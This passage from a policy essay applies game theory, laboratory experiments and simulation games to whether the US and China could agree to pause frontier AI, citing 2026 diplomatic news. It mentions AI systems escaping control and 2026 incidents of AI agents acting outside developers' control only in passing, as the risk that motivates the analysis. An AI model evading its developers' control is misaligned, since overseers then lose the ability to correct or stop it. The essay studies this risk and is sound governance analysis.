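Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. Their theory predicts that groups succeed when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than a critical width and fail when it is wider, and behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that width. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, the critical width is about 16 chips. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore make no difference, because an extra chip would still be worth only 35 cents to the person who contributed it.

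Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it can escape control. Suppose that the dangerous level is equally likely to be any of the next 100 steps of progress. Each step is worth 1 to the state that takes it, and a catastrophe would cost that state 30. The first step carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.3, so the state takes it. Each safe step makes the next one more dangerous because fewer steps remain, but the state stops only after 70 steps, having run a 70 per cent risk of catastrophe in total. If it also counted a loss of 30 to each of nine other states, it would not take the first step.

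If researchers could show that the danger threshold lay somewhere in the next ten steps, the first step would carry an expected loss of 3, and a selfish state would stop at once. Research that locates the threshold can therefore support a pause even if it doesn't make any system safer. But the experiments suggest that the research has to narrow the threshold's possible range a great deal before behaviour changes.

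A treaty can set a precise legal limit on training runs even if no one knows where the danger starts. The limit in MIRI's draft is so low that DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it fourfold without causing a catastrophe. This leaves a wide safety margin, but it also means a small breach would look harmless to the state committing it. Fear of catastrophe would not be enough to keep states below the limit, so the treaty would have to rely on inspectors and penalties.

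The uncertainty about AI may also be of the kind that most harms cooperation. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game knew the odds for each possible threshold, whereas AI researchers disagree about the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* tested both known and unknown odds. Every group succeeded when the threshold was known. Uncertainty generally did harm, especially when players didn't know the odds. Groups did better when their members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. Governments could do the same before a treaty is ready, for instance by opening some of their data centres to inspectors.

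### The "Intelligence Rising" games

Role-playing games don't specify exact payoffs, but they include things that laboratory experiments omit, such as elections, spies and the possibility of war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, "Intelligence Rising", held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants, usually split into four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. The teams competed to build "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game. Each turn, a team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort, and it could keep either decision secret.

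The teams usually raced. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in private. The teams tended to split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often turned to military action to stop the other from deploying its system. Katzke and Futerman expected a race to carry this danger. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, which suggests that a lead would be hard to keep.

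In some games, players agreed to slow down, usually after a government had taken control of its companies or partnered with them. Even then, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. Still, good outcomes almost always required some coordination between rivals. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement often depends on assuring each side that the other will respect its autonomy and form of government, whoever finishes first. This is similar to making second place acceptable to a laggard, but here the laggard wants political security more than a share of the profits.

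This evidence is suggestive at best. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they don't report how many agreements the players made or how many of those held. The game is partly meant to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules may make such risks more prominent than they would be in a real negotiation.

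The players were better informed than those in the other experiments. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Many players came from circles that already worried about AI risk, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where that concern is widespread. These players often raced even though they might be expected to be unusually willing to cooperate. This suggests that concern about the danger does not by itself produce an agreement, although the game had given them rivals to beat.

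## What the United States and China appear to want

Outsiders have to infer what a government wants from what its leaders say, fund and sign. By early December 2026, the evidence suggested that the Trump administration would not want a pause even if China joined it. China's position was harder to read, because much of what its leaders said was consistent with either fearing a loss of control of AI or trying to catch up.

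### How dangerous each government thinks AI is

President Trump and his officials now call all AI "super intelligence", so their remarks about it cover ordinary AI as well as the systems a pause would target. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports his speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. That is milder than his talk of a "sick conspiracy" in September, but a leader who believes AI is almost completely good probably expects too little harm from losing control of it to want a pause.

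Chinese President Xi Jinping sounds more worried. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to an account by the state news agency Xinhua in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A safety framework that Chinese authorities backed in September 2025 also lists loss of control among the risks. But neither shows how likely Chinese leaders think a disaster is, or what they would give up to prevent one.

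In both countries, the public's views differ from those of the leadership. In a poll published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI, 64 per cent of American adults thought that developers should not build it until it was shown to be safe, or should never build it. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The surveys of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues used are relevant here only if leaders share the researchers' fears.

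Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control seem to have changed the American and Chinese governments' procedures more than their positions. In September they agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant even then to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He still opposed them two months later.

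An incident can also make a government more eager to race. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He concludes that America must stay ahead, although the same attacks could also be evidence that advanced AI is hard for anyone to control.

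### What each government expects to gain by winning

In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He made no exception for rules that China also followed. Taken literally, this means he would rather see both countries race than both pause (R > C). When both players have this preference, game theorists call the game Deadlock. If pausing also forfeits economic benefits worth 15, the two-player payoffs in the first section (T = 36, C = 32, R = 20, S = 16) change, with C falling to 17 and S to 1. Each state then prefers a joint race to a joint pause, so neither would benefit from better inspections or harsher penalties.

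Bessent gives a different reason for staying ahead. If the lead matters because Chinese systems are dangerous, proof that China had stopped would remove much of the need for it. By his argument, racing is better than pausing alone (R > S), which is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The president and his chief negotiator on AI may therefore see the situation as different games, and a rival can't be sure whose view would prevail.

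Researchers disagree about whether Chinese leaders are racing to superintelligence. The British think tank Chatham House considers artificial general intelligence, and the strategic advantage it promises, the main goal of the competition between the two powers. Sceptics say Chinese policy is mostly about using existing AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI, but none for building a superintelligence. TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* reports a Chinese industry official's claims about applied AI: more than 30 per cent of large manufacturers use AI, and companies have developed over 400 models of humanoid robot.

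The same official promised continued support for advanced chips and algorithms, and plans for AI inspired by the human brain. Some Chinese companies are more explicit. The head of Alibaba said in 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and the founder of DeepSeek has long described general intelligence as his company's aim. A government that wants useful factory software may end up with a frontier programme anyway, because its companies need many of the same chips and engineers for both.

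Xi's speeches emphasise sharing AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. If everyone shared the technology, the winner's advantage would shrink and restraint would be easier. But a country that is behind gains from sharing whether or not it fears superintelligence.

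If the sceptics are right, China has not joined the United States in racing to build superintelligence, so the United States could slow down at little risk. If it keeps racing publicly, however, it might persuade Chinese leaders that superintelligence is worth having.

### How far apart the two countries are

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The average is close to the six months that both Gan and Scher's team use.

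Such estimates compare models that companies have released, so they would not include a secret programme. The gap between companies' releases can also differ from the gap between the systems they have built. If an American company waits four months to release a new system and a Chinese company waits only one, a seven-month gap between their releases means a ten-month gap between the systems. If the Chinese company waits longer than the American one, the true gap is smaller than the gap between releases.

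Comparing the two countries' investment and chips gives a different picture from comparing their released models. Chatham House puts Chinese AI investment at a projected $98 billion for 2025 and private American investment at $110 billion, though the American figure excludes public money. Bessent, while defending his government's export limits, said Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, China would find it hard to assemble a large secret programme, and the United States would have more time to detect it.

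In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is the harder state to persuade. In public in 2026, however, the United States, the leader, rejected limits, while China, the laggard, asked for cooperation. This may be because the American government sees less danger than the Chinese government does, or because Washington wants the economic benefits of speed, which the model leaves out. China's requests may also reveal little, since nobody has yet asked Beijing to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

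### What the two governments have agreed to

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not fully agree on the dialogue's name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence".

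The next exchange was due in November, and Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

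In Shenzhen, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Neither side has explained how compliance would be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

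These commitments affect how states use AI and what they tell each other. None limits how capable a system may become or how fast a country may develop it. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't limit speed either. It is voluntary and doesn't bind the government. Its auditors might one day help convince China that American laboratories had slowed down, but only if the United States first decided that they should slow down, and let China see the audit results. Amodei's call to pace the frontier shows that at least one company leader would accept limits that his government will not yet impose.

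On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry said such rules were meant to suppress Chinese AI and departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險*. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting exports.

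American officials see no contradiction between seeking stability and seeking an advantage over China. In The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, says the US wants both "strategic stability" and a favourable balance of power. A country that is behind may doubt that these aims are compatible when deciding whether to pause, and each new restriction makes second place harder to accept.

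The United States has also been organising its partners. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain. A coalition of this kind could someday cut off chips to a state that breached a pause. So far this coalition's purpose is to secure its members' own supplies and technology, and it doesn't include Taiwan, which has the most important chipmaker, or the Netherlands, which has the most important maker of chipmaking machines.

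The two militaries have made steadier progress. Their officers met twice in November, once about crisis communications and once about unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. An agreement about data centres would presumably take much longer than one about ships.

### How domestic politics can break a pause

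The models treat each country as one player with one set of payoffs. In practice a few people decide, and their interests differ from the country's. In the two-player example from the first section, the game was a trust game when the expected loss from racing was 8 and a prisoner's dilemma when it was 2. A leader who expects to be out of office before most of the damage occurs might count only a quarter of a loss of 8. That leader would act as though the country were in a prisoner's dilemma when it is in a trust game.

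Pressure from companies can have the same effect. With the full loss of 8, racing alone was worth 28 and a joint pause 32. If investment, donations and a rising stock market make racing alone worth 6 more to the leader than to the country, the leader values it at 34 and prefers it to a joint pause. Repeated play could still restrain such a leader, but only if inspectors were likely to expose a breach before the leader left office.

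Chatham House describes the influence of companies, which have commercial reasons to resist disclosure and limits on capability. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, while the British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over its first two years. Regulators rarely have the staff or computing power to test frontier models themselves, so they depend on what developers choose to report. A government may misjudge its own payoffs because most of what it knows about the danger comes from companies that would lose money from a pause.

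A pause is also hard to campaign on, because its downsides would be immediate and obvious to the people affected, while its benefit would be a disaster that doesn't happen. Trade deals are easier to promote to voters. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that an agreement on farm goods could help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Public worry about AI could make a pause easier to campaign on. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded to a November essay on losing control of AI by demanding that Congress pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that essay, and he wrote the sabotage strategy described earlier with two others.

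A new president can also abandon an agreement that a predecessor meant to keep. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". His term ends in January 2029, and the pause in MIRI's draft could last for decades. If each American presidential election had a one-in-five chance of producing a president who abandoned the pause, the pause would have a 51 per cent chance of surviving three elections. Trump won the first presidential election after the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and withdrew from the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

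China's leaders face no contested national election, so they may find it easier to promise many years of restraint. But no independent court or opposition party could stop them from changing their minds, and few journalists could report it if they did. Other countries would have to rely on inspectors for information about China that, in the case of the United States, they could partly get from newspapers and lawsuits.

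### Whether cooperation has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House wrote before the September talks that durable rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis, when governments clearly have more to lose politically by doing nothing than by coordinating. It gives several reasons. The United States hosts many of the largest companies and sees no reason to constrain them through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights and training processes. International bodies cannot enforce rules on either country, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, including what counts as evidence of danger.

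History gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed the partial test ban within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. In the terms of the models, a crisis leads both governments at once to expect more harm from losing control, which research has not done.

Countries sometimes reach agreements before a catastrophe. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. The incident channel and the understanding about nuclear decisions, though modest, were also reached without a catastrophe. Chen's advice that the two sides begin with something easy to build trust was about trade, but it would apply to AI too. Gilad Abiri proposes one possible next step in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

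These examples are weak because governments were asked to give up things they didn't badly want. A pause would require them to give up much more, so Chatham House is probably right that the present leaders won't agree to one without a shock. But waiting for a crisis is a poor plan, even if one is probably needed. The first serious loss of control might be too large to recover from. A smaller one might lead each side to blame the other, much as governments argued for years over the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. A crisis also wouldn't create the means to verify a pause, which Harack and colleagues expect to take about five years of work. Governments that had done that work beforehand could at least use a crisis to reach an agreement.

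China's objection to inspections may also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because inspectors can count chips, seal buildings and measure electricity use without seeing model weights. They would need more access only to check what permitted data centres were computing.

### Signals that would tell the games apart

A government's promises are weak evidence about its payoffs, because almost any government would like its rival to pause. One that intends to race has as much reason to talk about cooperation as one that is frightened. Its response to certain situations would be more informative:

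| Situation | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival offers equal limits, with inspections and penalties that work | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| The rival demonstrably stops first | Keeps racing | Keeps racing | Stops too |
| Inspections lapse while the rival is still pausing | Resumes | Resumes, probably in secret | Keeps the pause |

Accepting inspections therefore shows that a state wants a joint pause, but not that it would keep to the pause without them. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would refuse the offer in the top row, though China has never made that offer. The other two situations have not arisen.

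A state can also reveal its payoffs by making a sacrifice. Suppose one government expects a loss of 8 from racing and another expects a loss of 2, and each faces a rival who is racing but would pause if convinced. If the rival were convinced, the more worried government would go from a joint race worth 12 to a joint pause worth 32, a gain of 20. The less worried government would go from a joint race worth 18 to racing alone, worth 34, a gain of 16. A sacrifice of 18 is therefore worthwhile only for the more worried government, so a rival who sees it can infer which kind of government it faces. A sacrifice of 5 is worthwhile for both, so the rival can't infer this from it.

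Smaller experiments are still useful if each side watches how the other responds. For example, the United States could delay releasing models above some level until it had shared safety tests with China, and see whether Chinese developers did the same. But a government that keeps a small promise may still break a larger one if doing so would give it a decisive advantage.

The Soviet Union tried this with nuclear tests. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing and invited the United States to join him. The following summer he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, far more access than Moscow had allowed before. The Reagan administration kept testing, arguing that it needed the tests to keep its arsenal reliable, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Better evidence of Soviet restraint did not change the American choice, so the United States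 was not in a trust game on this issue.
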